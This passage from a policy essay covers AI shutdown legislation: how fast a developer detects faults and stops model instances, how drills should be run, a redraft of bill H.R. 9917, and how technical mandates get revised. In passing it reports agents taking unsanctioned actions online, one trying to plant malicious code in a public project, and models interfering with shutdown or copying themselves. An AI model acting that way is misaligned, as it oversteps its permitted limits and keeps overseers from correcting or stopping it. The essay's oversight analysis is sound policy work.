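| 1 hour | 600,000 | 61,500 | 9% |
| 1 day | 14.4 million | 61,500 | 0.4% |
| 15 days | 216 million | 61,500 | 0.03% |

H.R. 9917 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so a Secretary who relied on that report could issue an order two weeks late. California's experts would shorten the state's 15-day deadline to 48 hours, but a model taking 10,000 actions a minute could still take 28.8 million in that time if the company had not stopped it.

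Getting the slow instances to stop as fast as the others would prevent 11,500 actions. Noticing the fault 69 seconds earlier would prevent just as many. For most faults, money spent on monitoring will therefore prevent more harm than money spent on a faster switch.

This conclusion depends on the switch eventually reaching every instance. If the remaining 100 never stop, they take 6,000 actions an hour, and after 100 hours they have taken as many actions as a one-hour delay in detection would have allowed. If they can copy themselves and double in number every hour, there will be 12,800 of them after seven hours, more than when the developer gave the order. A few remaining instances in a payment system may also do more harm than thousands in a writing tool. The law should therefore require the developer to stop every instance under its control, with the strictest time limit for instances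 that can copy themselves or affect critical services.

A cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute gives an idea of what good detection can achieve. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Eurasia Review reports that after the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. One agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The institute was watching a small experiment it had designed itself, and a company with millions of customers will have a harder time telling when an agent is faulty and when it is just busy.

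### What a drill should measure

Shutdown differs from most AI safety techniques because an inspector can time the result. A legislature could write a performance standard requiring, for example, that 99 percent of instances stop within 10 minutes and all within an hour. The figures would have to come from drills, which H.R. 9917 does not require. The bill provides for an audit only after a company reports that it has carried out an emergency order.

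California's experts want developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language report on the proposal, adds that independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically, to check that models cannot resist shutdown or copy their components to other servers. Developers would have to coordinate the procedures with cloud companies. A useful drill would record these figures:

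1. The time from a planted fault to the first alert, and from the alert to the order. Staff should not know when the fault is coming, and some drills should fall at night or on a holiday, when the person with authority is hard to reach.
2. The time until half, 99 percent and all of the instances have stopped, including those on partners' servers.
3. Whether the agents' other processes have stopped too. Eurasia Review recommends independent records for this, such as the logs of the services the agents were using, because the control panel may confirm an order that has failed.
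4. How long customers take to switch to a backup, and which services stop working in the meantime. An earlier version of the model may share the fault, so at least one backup should not use the same model.
5. Whether the company has kept the weights and logs, which investigators will need, and can restart safely.

A full stop of a popular model would annoy or harm customers, so a company can't do one every week. It can stop one region or one product at a time and send the traffic to an earlier model, as it already does when it retires a version. Frequent partial drills also give a better estimate of how often the switch fails. After three successful full drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence, and after 12 it could be as high as 22 percent. A hundred successful partial drills would lower that limit to 3 percent for the parts they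 tested. The company should repeat the drill after changing the model, because a new version may use more tools or start more processes.

The observers' independence matters as much here as in red-teaming. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with the laboratories to get more work. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors. A drill that includes a model trying to avoid being stopped also needs the same containment as any other dangerous test.

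### The cases for and against

Supporters start from the incidents of summer 2026. The central example in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) is that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. The episode is a good argument for detection, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to shut the models down during those days, but a weaker one for H.R. 9917, which probably would not have covered it.

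ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, has a better argument for giving governments the power to order a shutdown. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a developer that notices a serious problem in another company's system. Reaching the right people there and persuading them to stop could take hours or days. A government might also need to stop several companies at once, and it has no infrastructure for doing so. A list of people at each company who must answer at any hour, and a tested way to verify that an order is genuine, would solve much of this problem at little cost.

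A company also loses revenue and customers when it stops its model, while strangers may bear most of the harm if it waits. That is a reason not to leave the decision wholly to the company, as Kennedy's bill does. Liability gives the company some reason to act. California's attorney general, for example, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the same week the state published its recommendations, but the suit came only after the damage.

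Critics worry that a shutdown switch could itself cause harm. The title of a 2026 Washington Examiner piece, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, states the most extreme version of this objection. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on one model, a mistaken or forged shutdown order could interrupt all of them at once, and a hostile state would have reason to steal the means of issuing one. The order should therefore need more than one person's approval, and the company should have a backup ready for critical customers. The risk grows as more services depend on the model, which is also when an emergency stop would be needed most.

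The uncertainty that Klaassen and Frazier identify is a strong objection to letting the government order shutdowns, because officials with a vague test could stop a model for reasons unrelated to safety. California's proposed test is narrower in one way than that of H.R. 9917, which counts any pursuit of an unintended goal as a loss of control. That definition could cover ordinary software bugs. A government shutdown power should have a threshold of serious harm, and a court should be able to review an order within days.

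None of this is much of an objection to requiring only that developers be able to shut down their models. A company that cannot stop its own model is in a bad position whether or not the government can order a shutdown, and most of the required equipment already exists. Paul's concern about breadth supports limiting the duty to developers of the most capable models, and his request for more study supports holding drills before setting numerical limits.

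### Grades for hosted and open-weight models

| Question | Hosted models that the developer controls | Open-weight copies on others' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work in controlled tests? | The separate steps do; little public evidence on a complete stop | No; the developer has nothing to switch off |
| Does it work in the field? | Developers have withdrawn models, but have published little on how fast the last instance stopped | No |
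| Does it withstand an opponent? | Uncertain; some models interfere with shutdown in the laboratory, and thieves keep stolen copies | No; the user simply declines |
| Does it carry over to new systems? | Less well to agents that start other processes or hold their own logins | No |
| Can an inspector verify it? | Yes, by timing drills and checking independent records | Only that the developer's own servers have stopped |
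| Grade | Partly proven | Unproven |

According to Al Bayan, California's experts concede in their report that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and they treat a complete shutdown as a last resort. Cloud companies could stop copies running on their servers if someone told them which ones, but they couldn't stop a copy run by someone with enough chips of their own. For a model with dangerous capabilities, the key decision is whether to publish the weights at all, because no shutdown clause can reverse publication.

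For hosted models, the evidence supports requiring developers to be able to stop every instance, training job and agent process they control, to have agreements with the cloud companies that run other copies, and to hold regular drills with an independent observer. Developers should report how long detection takes as well as how long stopping takes. The law should cover models under test and unreleased models as well as products on sale, because the July break-in and the British institute's incident both happened during evaluations.

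## Writing the clause so that a better method can satisfy it

When a law requires watermarks, drills or a way to shut models down, its wording can let companies switch to a better method as soon as one appears or make them wait for an amendment. The legal devices below are listed roughly in the order a drafter would try them, and most laws combine several.

### Requiring a result

The simplest way is to require the result the technique is supposed to achieve, without naming the technique. The American standard on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, does this. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a new car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles an hour if a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 if it detects a pedestrian. Inspectors can test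 this on a track without knowing how the system works.

The regulator can still misjudge what engineers can achieve. Carmakers already fit some form of automatic braking to almost every new light vehicle, but the standard demands more than those systems do. In November 2026 NHTSA moved to delay the deadline by two years, to September 2031 for large manufacturers and 2032 for small ones. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the agency was concerned manufacturers might be unable to certify their cars, and therefore to sell them. The delay is only a proposed rule, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, so carmakers have to plan for two possible dates.

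A clause that requires a function but sets no numerical limit is easier to meet and harder to enforce. H.R. 9917 sets no time limit, so a company that needed three days to shut a system down could claim to comply.

### Qualifying the duty

Drafters who fear demanding the impossible add a qualifier. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires robust marking only "as far as this is technically feasible", and lists the "generally acknowledged state of the art" among the factors to consider. Such qualifiers let the law keep up with technology without an amendment, but their effect depends on who interprets them. German law distinguishes three levels of technical standard, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in 1978 in a case about a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar.

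| Phrase | What a company must do | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Follow the prevailing practice of the trade | Practitioners; a court only has to find out what most of them think |
| State of the art | Use methods at the front of technical development, even if most practitioners have not accepted them | Officials and judges, who have to weigh experts' disagreements |
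| State of science and technology | Take the precautions that the latest science considers necessary, or do without a license if engineers cannot yet provide them | The licensing authority, advised by scientists |

The European phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" falls between the first two levels. In AI, much of that acknowledgment will come from the companies the law regulates. Each company will also be the first to interpret the phrase, and an authority will object later if it has the staff.

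A drafter can limit this problem by naming the body that decides and the evidence it must consider. The clause should also specify whose abilities count. If "feasible" means feasible for the company in question, the least capable company has the lightest duty. If it means what any company in the industry has already done at a reasonable cost, one company's progress raises the duty for the rest.

### Offering a safe harbor

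Under a safe harbor, authorities treat anyone who follows a stated method as compliant but don't make that method compulsory. Europe's presumption of conformity for systems that meet a harmonised standard works this way. A safe harbor gives companies certainty, which matters most to small ones that can't afford a long argument with a regulator.

A safe harbor can discourage better methods almost as strongly as a mandate. Suppose an accident would cost a company $100 million in damages. The method named in the safe harbor leaves a 2 percent chance of an accident each year, and a new method at the same price leaves a 1 percent chance. With no safe harbor, the new method saves the company $1 million a year in expected damages. If the safe harbor blocks all claims against companies that use the named method, the company expects to pay no damages with the old method and $1 million a year with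 the new one. It would therefore lose money by switching to the safer method, even though the law allows it.

California's legislature considered such a rule for AI and dropped it. According to the bill versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft gave a developer a defense against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified the model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the enacted text, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it, so a developer that uses a newer method loses little. A drafter who still wants a safe harbor can open it to any method that achieves the same result.

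### Accepting an equivalent method

Under an equivalence clause, another method counts if someone shows that it works at least as well as the named one. The European marking code has such a clause, and the US Clean Air Act has had one for decades. Section 111 of the Act lets the EPA require particular equipment or a work practice where it cannot feasibly set or enforce an emission limit, for example because gas escapes from thousands of valves instead of one chimney. Anyone may then ask to use an "alternative means of emission limitation". The EPA must allow it if the applicant proves, after public notice and an opportunity for a hearing, that it will reduce the pollutant at least as much. The agency must also replace the equipment rule with an emission limit once writing and enforcing one becomes feasible.

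This wording lets an inventor who owns no plant apply, which matters because newcomers devised many of the substitutes that Ashford and colleagues studied. It also prevents the agency from refusing a proven alternative out of caution.

But proving that a new method is equivalent requires measurement, and the clause applies mainly where measurement is difficult. Plants traditionally found leaks by sending workers to hold an instrument at each valve. An infrared camera can scan many valves at once but may miss small leaks. When the EPA accepted cameras in 2008, it still required plants that used them to check with the old instrument once a year. The agency has also approved some unusual flares plant by plant, so the next plant has to submit its own application.

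An AI law would raise the same difficulty. A developer with a new red-teaming method cannot prove that it finds as many faults as the old one unless testers try both on a model with known faults. A usable equivalence clause therefore needs to specify how to measure equivalence, who must prove it, and what happens if the agency never answers.

### Starting the duty only when the technique is ready

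A legislature can also pass a mandate now and let it take effect once the technique meets a set test. Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure law did this for technology that stops drunk people from driving. It ordered the Department of Transportation to issue a safety standard by November 2024 requiring the technology in new passenger cars. The law did not name a device, and according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*, regulators can choose among monitors that sample the air in the car, fingertip readers that measure blood alcohol, and scanners that watch the driver's eyes and head.

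Carmakers have no duty until NHTSA issues the standard, and then they have two to three years to comply. Like all American vehicle safety standards, it must be practicable, meet a safety need and be objective. If it would not meet these requirements, the Transportation Department may extend the deadline for issuing it by up to three years, to November 2027, and must report to Congress every year in the meantime.

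NHTSA missed the 2024 deadline. In February 2026 it told Congress that the technology was not yet accurate, fast or reliable enough for a mandate, and that its error rate around the legal alcohol limit was "unacceptably high", according to Blaze Media's critical opinion article *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026). National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) reports that in June the agency announced a 48-participant simulator study of driver monitoring. In late October it still had not proposed a standard. Congress has kept the mandate, and the House voted 268 to 164 in early 2026 against removing its funding.

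The number of car trips explains much of the delay. NHTSA estimates that Americans take about 227 billion a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, warned that wrongly stopping even one trip in 10,000 could affect thousands of sober drivers every day. By NHTSA's estimate, that would be about 62,000 trips a day. But drunk driving causes more than 10,000 deaths a year in the United States.

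The law has so far avoided a repeat of the seat-belt interlock by waiting for the technology. But it required the technology to detect impairment accurately without giving a permissible error rate, so inventors don't know how accurate it must be, and the agency has to devise the test as well as apply it. Carmakers also know more than anyone about whether the technology is ready, and they have a reason to report that it isn't. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives to a drunk driver, sees each request for more time as a decision to let more people die.

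The agency faces no penalty for being late, and lateness is normal. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* cites a Congressional Research Service count of 22 rules that Congress ordered from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015. By 2022, NHTSA had issued six of them, all after their deadlines. A drafter who makes a duty depend on an agency's finding should therefore expect the finding to come late and provide a weaker duty that applies until then.

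### Letting licensed verifiers write the tests

A state can set the requirements and license private bodies to turn them into tests. California took the first steps in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two acts. According to the Governor, AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations.

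By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so a verifier can adopt a better test without a new law. Each designated organization must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods. The agency must also review its own criteria regularly as technology changes.

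SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier, but the November 2026 report that Newsom commissioned recommends such a requirement. Under its proposals, as summarized by UA.News, the state would set mandatory standards for large developers, and licensed verifiers would turn those standards into testing procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. The legislature would have to pass another law to make these recommendations binding.

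The weak point is the verifiers' independence. SB 813 lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The verifier still has a reason to please the company, because it may want to be hired again. Verifiers can also depend on companies for more than payment. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Verifiers would have less reason to please companies if the state assigned them. Under the November report's proposal, the state could also revoke the licenses of verifiers that lose their independence or expertise, according to CalMatters.

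Even honest verifiers may settle on one checklist. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies already have for similar purposes. Both provisions save money and make results comparable, but they also favor familiar methods. Suppose three verifiers each miss 40 percent of serious faults. If their methods are independent, all three will miss a given fault 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they use the same checklist and so miss the same faults, that figure rises to 40 percent, and a company that hires all three learns no more than it would from one.

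According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have set advanced safety standards above the legal minimum. That would have given companies an incentive to exceed the minimum, but the enacted version left the standards out. The state could also test verifiers by giving each one the same model with planted faults and publishing how many it finds. A verifier with an unusual method could then earn its license through its results.

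### A redraft of H.R. 9917

The shutdown clause of H.R. 9917 shows how these devices fit together. The redraft below replaces subsection (b) of the bill's text from the US House of Representatives and puts the test method before the limits. The numbers in it are illustrative, and figures from trial drills should replace them.

> (b) Shutdown capability.
>
> (1) Interim duty. Beginning 90 days after enactment, a covered entity shall maintain the technical capability to stop inference and training of its covered technology, end or suspend any user's access, slow the technology or disable one of its capabilities, and move users to a backup. Within 180 days after enactment it shall hold a trial drill and report the measured times to the Secretary.
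>
> (2) Test method. Within 180 days after enactment the Secretary shall publish a draft method for measuring how fast a covered entity stops its technology. The Secretary shall try the method on the systems of at least three covered entities and publish a final method within 365 days after enactment. Two observers who measure the same drill by the final method must obtain times within 10 percent of each other. If the Secretary has not published a final method within 545 days after enactment, each covered entity shall use a method its observer selects, until the Secretary publishes one.
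>
> (3) Performance. Beginning 180 days after a method applies under paragraph (2), a covered entity shall stop the following within the stated time after an authorized person's order:
> (A) 99 percent of the instances it controls, within 10 minutes;
> (B) all instances it controls, and every process they started, within 60 minutes; and
> (C) any instance that can start other instances or that acts on critical infrastructure, within 5 minutes, leaving the infrastructure in a safe state.
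> An entity controls an instance if it can stop the instance itself or can require another company to do so. A small business concern has two more years to comply with this paragraph.
>
> (4) Drills. A covered entity shall hold a full drill every 12 months and within 30 days after releasing a new version of its covered technology. Every 30 days it shall hold a partial drill on at least 300 instances that the observer selects at random from all sites. The Secretary shall assign the observer. In a full drill the observer shall introduce a harmless fault without warning the staff, and shall record the times to the alert, the order and the stop. The Secretary shall publish these times, despite subsection (f).
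>
> (5) Equivalent methods. Any person may apply for approval of a method that does not meet the limits in paragraph (3). The Secretary shall approve it if the applicant shows in drills that, after the order, the technology takes no more actions affecting outside systems than it would if the entity exactly met those limits. The Secretary shall decide within 90 days and publish the reasons, and any covered entity may use an approved method. If the Secretary does not decide in time, a covered entity may use the method provisionally once an observer confirms the applicant's results.
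>
> (6) Incident reports. A covered entity shall report a covered incident to the Secretary within 48 hours after becoming aware of it.

A short calculation can show whether a method meets the equivalence clause. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that each take one action a minute. If it only just meets the first two limits in paragraph (3), the agents take at most 105,000 actions after the order (9,900 × 10, plus 100 × 60). Another company with the same number of agents might block all their network access within 2 minutes but need 3 hours to end the programs. It would miss the time limits, but its agents would take only about 20,000 actions that affected anyone else, so it could use its method under paragraph (5).

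If all 300 sampled instances stop in time, the failure rate is probably below about 1 percent, provided that the instances don't all depend on the same server. Choosing them at random from every site makes a shared server less likely.

| Days after enactment | H.R. 9917 | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Secretary must issue the binding rule | Interim duty begins, without time limits |
| 180 | Voluntary standards due | Trial drills and draft test method due |
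| 365 | No new requirement | Final test method due |
| 545 | No new requirement | Time limits apply if the method was on time |
| 725 | No new requirement | Time limits apply at the latest, except for small businesses |

Paragraph (1) and the observer's power to select a method are meant to avoid the problem with the drunk-driving mandate, under which carmakers had no duty because the agency delayed. Paragraph (4) overrides subsection (f), which would exempt nonpublic information submitted by companies from public-records laws. Drills also close the loophole in the bill's 30-day grace period, because companies that must hold them can't avoid discovering defects.

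### What the redraft gives up

H.R. 9917 as introduced is shorter, and companies would know sooner what it requires of them. Under the redraft, a company would build its systems for about a year without knowing exactly how the government would measure them. The numbers might also change after the trials, and the company would then have to spend money twice.

The redraft would also be harder to enforce. Under the original, the department can fine a company that has no shutdown capability. Under the redraft, it may have to argue about when an instance stopped, whether an agent's script counts as a process, or whether an alternative method really prevents as many actions. A company with good lawyers could use each dispute to delay enforcement. A company could also lower its count of actions by arranging its logs so that ten changes to a file appear as one.

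Small companies would find these costs hardest to bear. The bill's revenue threshold excludes them for now, but the Secretary could lower it in a yearly update. If drills cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10 percent for one that earns $20 million. A small company also can't afford to prove that its own method is equivalent, so it will use the default or a method that a larger competitor has had approved. The two extra years and the rule that anyone may use an approved method make copying easier, but they don't make the drills cheaper.

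The redraft also needs a department that can run trials, assign observers and judge applications. If Congress doesn't expect to fund that work, it would do better to keep the interim duty and the drills and leave out the equivalence clause, because an agency that cannot evaluate alternatives will approve either all of them or none.

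## Revising a mandate after it is in force

An equivalence clause lets a company replace the named method, but it can't correct a limit that is too loose, a test that misses a new danger or a definition that covers the wrong companies. Fixing those requires changing the rule itself. Some procedures allow this within months, while others have left obsolete methods in force for decades.

### Seven ways to change a rule

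The legislature can amend or repeal any part of its own law, but it acts only when enough members care. Congress ended the seat-belt interlock requirement after about fourteen months, while Utah kept its digital-signature law for eleven years even though hardly anyone used it.

An agency can usually change a rule it wrote. In the United States, it normally publishes a proposal, invites comments and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court.

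A sunset clause gives a law an expiry date, so the law lapses unless the legislature renews it. Anyone who wants to keep the old method must then persuade the legislature to renew it, but a useful rule can lapse too. A federal program that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists expired in July 2023 because the Senate had not passed an extension that the House had approved. A scheduled review is safer, since the rule stays in force while an agency reconsiders it.

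In the European Union, Parliament and the Council can authorize the Commission to change non-essential parts of a law by delegated act. Under the AI Act, either can block such an act by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period. Committees can also update a standard or code that the law relies on, and a regulator can exempt a single company from the rule.

| Route | Example | Time |
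|---|---|---|
| Amending the statute | The EU's 2026 amendment of the AI Act | 8 months from proposal to force |
| Agency rulemaking | US workplace-safety rules, 1981–2010 | 7 years 9 months on average |
| Sunset clause | US chemical-plant security program | Lapsed on the set date |
| Scheduled review | US limits on hazardous air pollutants | At least every 8 years |
| Delegated act | EU AI Act | 3 to 6 months for objections, after drafting |
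| New or updated standard | First harmonised standard for the AI Act | About 3 years 5 months from request to use |
| Exemption | A driverless delivery vehicle in the US | About 16 months |

### Why a law cites one edition of a standard

A law that cites a technical standard usually cites one edition of it. US federal agencies must do this because federal rules on citing outside documents limit each approval to the edition the agency names. If a regulation adopted every future edition automatically, a private committee could change people's legal duties without a public hearing, and a court might find that the agency had unlawfully delegated its power. Companies also need to know which text an inspector will use. Similarly, in Europe, a new edition of a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission publishes a reference to it.

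A drafter can avoid some of the resulting delay by letting companies follow any later edition of the cited standard unless the agency objects within, say, 90 days. Companies could still comply by following the cited edition, so the standards committee could offer them a new method but not force it on them.

### Workplace rules that stayed in 1971

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) shows what happens without such a clause. The law that created it required it to adopt existing consensus standards, which industry bodies had written for voluntary use, within two years and without the usual hearings. Four decades after OSHA started in 1971, hundreds of its requirements still cited or drew on about 200 of these standards, and most had never changed, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability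 Office.

The industry bodies had meanwhile updated their own standards, so an employer who followed the current edition could be breaking OSHA's rules. Some employers may have put off adopting better equipment to avoid a citation. OSHA officials told GAO that citing a company for following the latest standard made the agency look bad.

Replacing the old text was slow. GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010, both new rules and substantive updates, took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years for a rule on scaffolds. Only 39 of the 93 months fell between proposal and final rule. Before proposing anything, OSHA had to show that the hazard posed a significant risk and that every affected industry could comply. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a GAO director told a Senate hearing that a quarter of the standards took ten years or more.

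Delays in writing safety rules have led to deaths. According to testimony published by the Senate HELP Committee, a federal safety board urged OSHA to write a rule on explosive dust. Two years later, with no rule in place, sugar dust exploded at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers.

OSHA tried two ways to set standards faster. In 1989 it updated its limits for hundreds of air contaminants in a single rule, but a court struck the rule down in 1992 because the agency had not justified each limit separately. OSHA can also issue an emergency standard at once, but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983. Courts suspended or overturned at least part of five of them, and by 2012 OSHA had not issued another.

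Deadlines helped agencies finish rules faster. Nine of the 58 standards had timetables set by Congress or a court, and they took 55 months on average. Deadlines may not account for all of the time saved, since Congress also excused some of these rules from procedural steps. Officials at the mine-safety agency warned that a deadline for one rule delays work on others. The EPA must review its technology-based limits on hazardous air pollutants at least every eight years, taking account of new control methods, but it need not prove again that the pollutant is dangerous. EPA officials said such requirements made their work easier. An AI law could also spare the agency from proving the danger again. An agency that wants to replace one shutdown test with another should have to show that the new test is better, without arguing again about whether runaway models are a risk.

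### Exemptions for one company at a time

A regulator can act faster if it changes the rule for only one applicant. NHTSA may temporarily exempt a carmaker from a safety standard, for example to try a new safety feature or because the vehicle is at least as safe overall. Such an exemption normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. In October 2018 Nuro applied for one for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people, because the standards required mirrors and a certain kind of windshield meant for a human driver. NHTSA granted it in February 2020.

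The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can exempt a plant from a rule if the exemption creates no undue risk and special circumstances exist, such as when following the rule would not serve its purpose. Operators can also propose alternatives to the engineering codes that the rules cite, if the alternatives provide an acceptable level of quality and safety. The commission publishes lists of approved variations on those codes, which other plants may use without making the same case again.

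Exemptions favor companies that can afford to apply, and they reduce the pressure to fix the rule for everyone. A cap on units, like a cap on vehicles, would do little to limit software, because one exempted AI model can serve millions of people within days. An AI exemption needs to limit the number of users or the duration, and to require that the results be published. If the agency grants, say, three exemptions for the same reason, it should have to propose changing the rule.

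### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for standalone systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. They depended on harmonised standards that didn't exist. The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the Council had expected to agree in late April 2026, but COBALT reports that they were still arguing over the list of regulated products. They reached a deal on 7 May, Parliament voted on 16 June, and the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

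The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The Commission had suggested starting the duties earlier if it found the standards and guidance ready, and on these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but don't depend on whether the standards are ready. The logging standard is planned for May 2027, only seven months before the first date, so another delay would bring back the same problem.

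There is a good case that the delay was a sensible correction. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation says that both the standards and the national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would have risked significantly higher costs. Companies would have paid for compliance systems based on guesses, then paid again when the standards arrived. The preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, also presents the changes as easing compliance without reducing protection. The amendment also added prohibitions on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent and for making child sexual abuse material.

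But protection did fall in some respects. People who apply for loans or jobs will wait 16 months longer for the safeguards. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) A provider that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the requirements. The provider then has a reason not to improve its product, like the owners of old American power plants. Developers who frequently update their models will lose the exemption sooner, so it matters most for systems that nobody maintains.

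The amendments to the Act weakened a duty on staff training that was already in force. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, and the new text states that they need not guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, overlooks this when it concludes that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force.

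Postponing the duties that needed standards was reasonable, but some of the postponed duties didn't need any. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to keep its logs for six months, suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous or name a competent overseer. Parliament and the Council could have let those duties start on time. The amendment also took effect only six days before the original deadline, which rewarded companies that had not prepared and gave the others a reason to wait next time.

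### The review duties in AI law

| Measure | Who reviews | What the review can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology | Recommends changes only to the definitions of covered models and companies | Every year |
| H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Definitions and the shutdown rule, but not the four functions in the statute | 90 days after enactment, then every year |
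| EU code on marking AI content | European Commission | The code, but not Article 50 itself | At least every two years |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | European Commission | Recommends changes for Parliament and the Council to adopt | Every year |
| California's November 2026 proposal | Office of Emergency Services | Safety guidance | After each emergency shutdown order |

The part of SB 53 that first caused trouble was its rule on which incidents companies must report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules want companies to report more kinds of incident, such as the recent break-ins. The law's yearly review does not cover that rule, so Governor Newsom ordered a separate review on 18 September 2026, less than nine months after the law took effect. The agencies published their recommendations 59 days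 later. Only the legislature can change what companies must report, but an executive order can speed up work that the legislature has already authorized. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the criteria for independent verification organizations are now due in May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813.

H.R. 9917, a US House bill, has the opposite problem, because it requires new rules faster than an agency is likely to write them. The first shutdown rule is due within three months of enactment, and another is due every year after that. If the department took 39 months to get from proposal to final text, as OSHA did on average, it would finish the first rule when the fourth was due. More likely, it would reissue the same rule each year. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to update the voluntary standards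 on how to shut a system down, which are the part most likely to go out of date.

The EU's marking code is easier to revise because it has less legal force, as it carries no presumption of conformity. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission can approve such codes without adopting a formal act. Giving up some legal force to make revision easier seems worthwhile for a technique as unsettled as watermarking.

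California's proposal, as UA.News summarizes it, ties the update to a state shutdown order. A company that stopped its own model in time would therefore not trigger a review, even though other companies might learn more from its experience than from a forced shutdown. Voluntary shutdowns and near misses should also trigger a review.

### How far AI can move between reviews

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year review cycle and 64-fold over two years. If a model could complete a one-hour task when the legislature passed a law, a model two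 years later could complete a 64-hour task, more than a week and a half of full-time work.

| Gap | Factor if length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 3.3 |
| 16 months (the EU's longer delay) | 16 | 4.9 |
| 2 years | 64 | 11 |
| 39 months (OSHA, proposal to final rule) | About 860 | 48 |

The last column uses the slower pace that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025. The bottom row is not a forecast, since nobody knows whether either trend will last that long. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond about 16 hours.

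These figures measure capability, not how quickly safety methods become outdated. A model's ability to work alone for a week does not make a digital signature easier to forge. Some safeguards have also improved as models did. The British institute found that the time its experts needed to break one kind rose from minutes to hours. Human oversight of decisions becomes outdated faster, since any model update can change how well people perform compared with the system. A drafter should therefore set a separate review interval for each technique. A requirement for a second check at login, for example, can probably go several years without a review.

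### Who resists a revision and who wants one

Suppose a company has spent $10 million on the technique the law requires, which costs $1 million a year to run. A better method costs $4 million to install and $0.5 million a year to run. The company would need eight years to recover the cost of switching, so it would rather keep the old rule. A new competitor would save $6 million at the start and $0.5 million a year by using the new method instead of the old one. The first company would therefore be worse off even if the law permitted the new method without requiring it, because its competitor's costs would fall.

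When a mandate is revised, the vendor of the named technique may lose sales, and auditors lose some of the work they put into training staff and writing checklists for it. Regulators ask these same vendors and auditors for advice because they know the technique best. A revision process should therefore take evidence from companies that neither sell nor use the technique.

New companies push to revise mandates, as do companies that risk a penalty for already following better practice. Victims and their families do too, usually after an accident. But companies also push for revisions that only lower their costs, and they may describe these in the same words as revisions that improve safety. The agency can tell the two apart by asking for test results, which should show that the new method prevents at least as much harm as the old one. Companies that only want to save money will mostly have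 figures on cost.

### Evidence that should start a review

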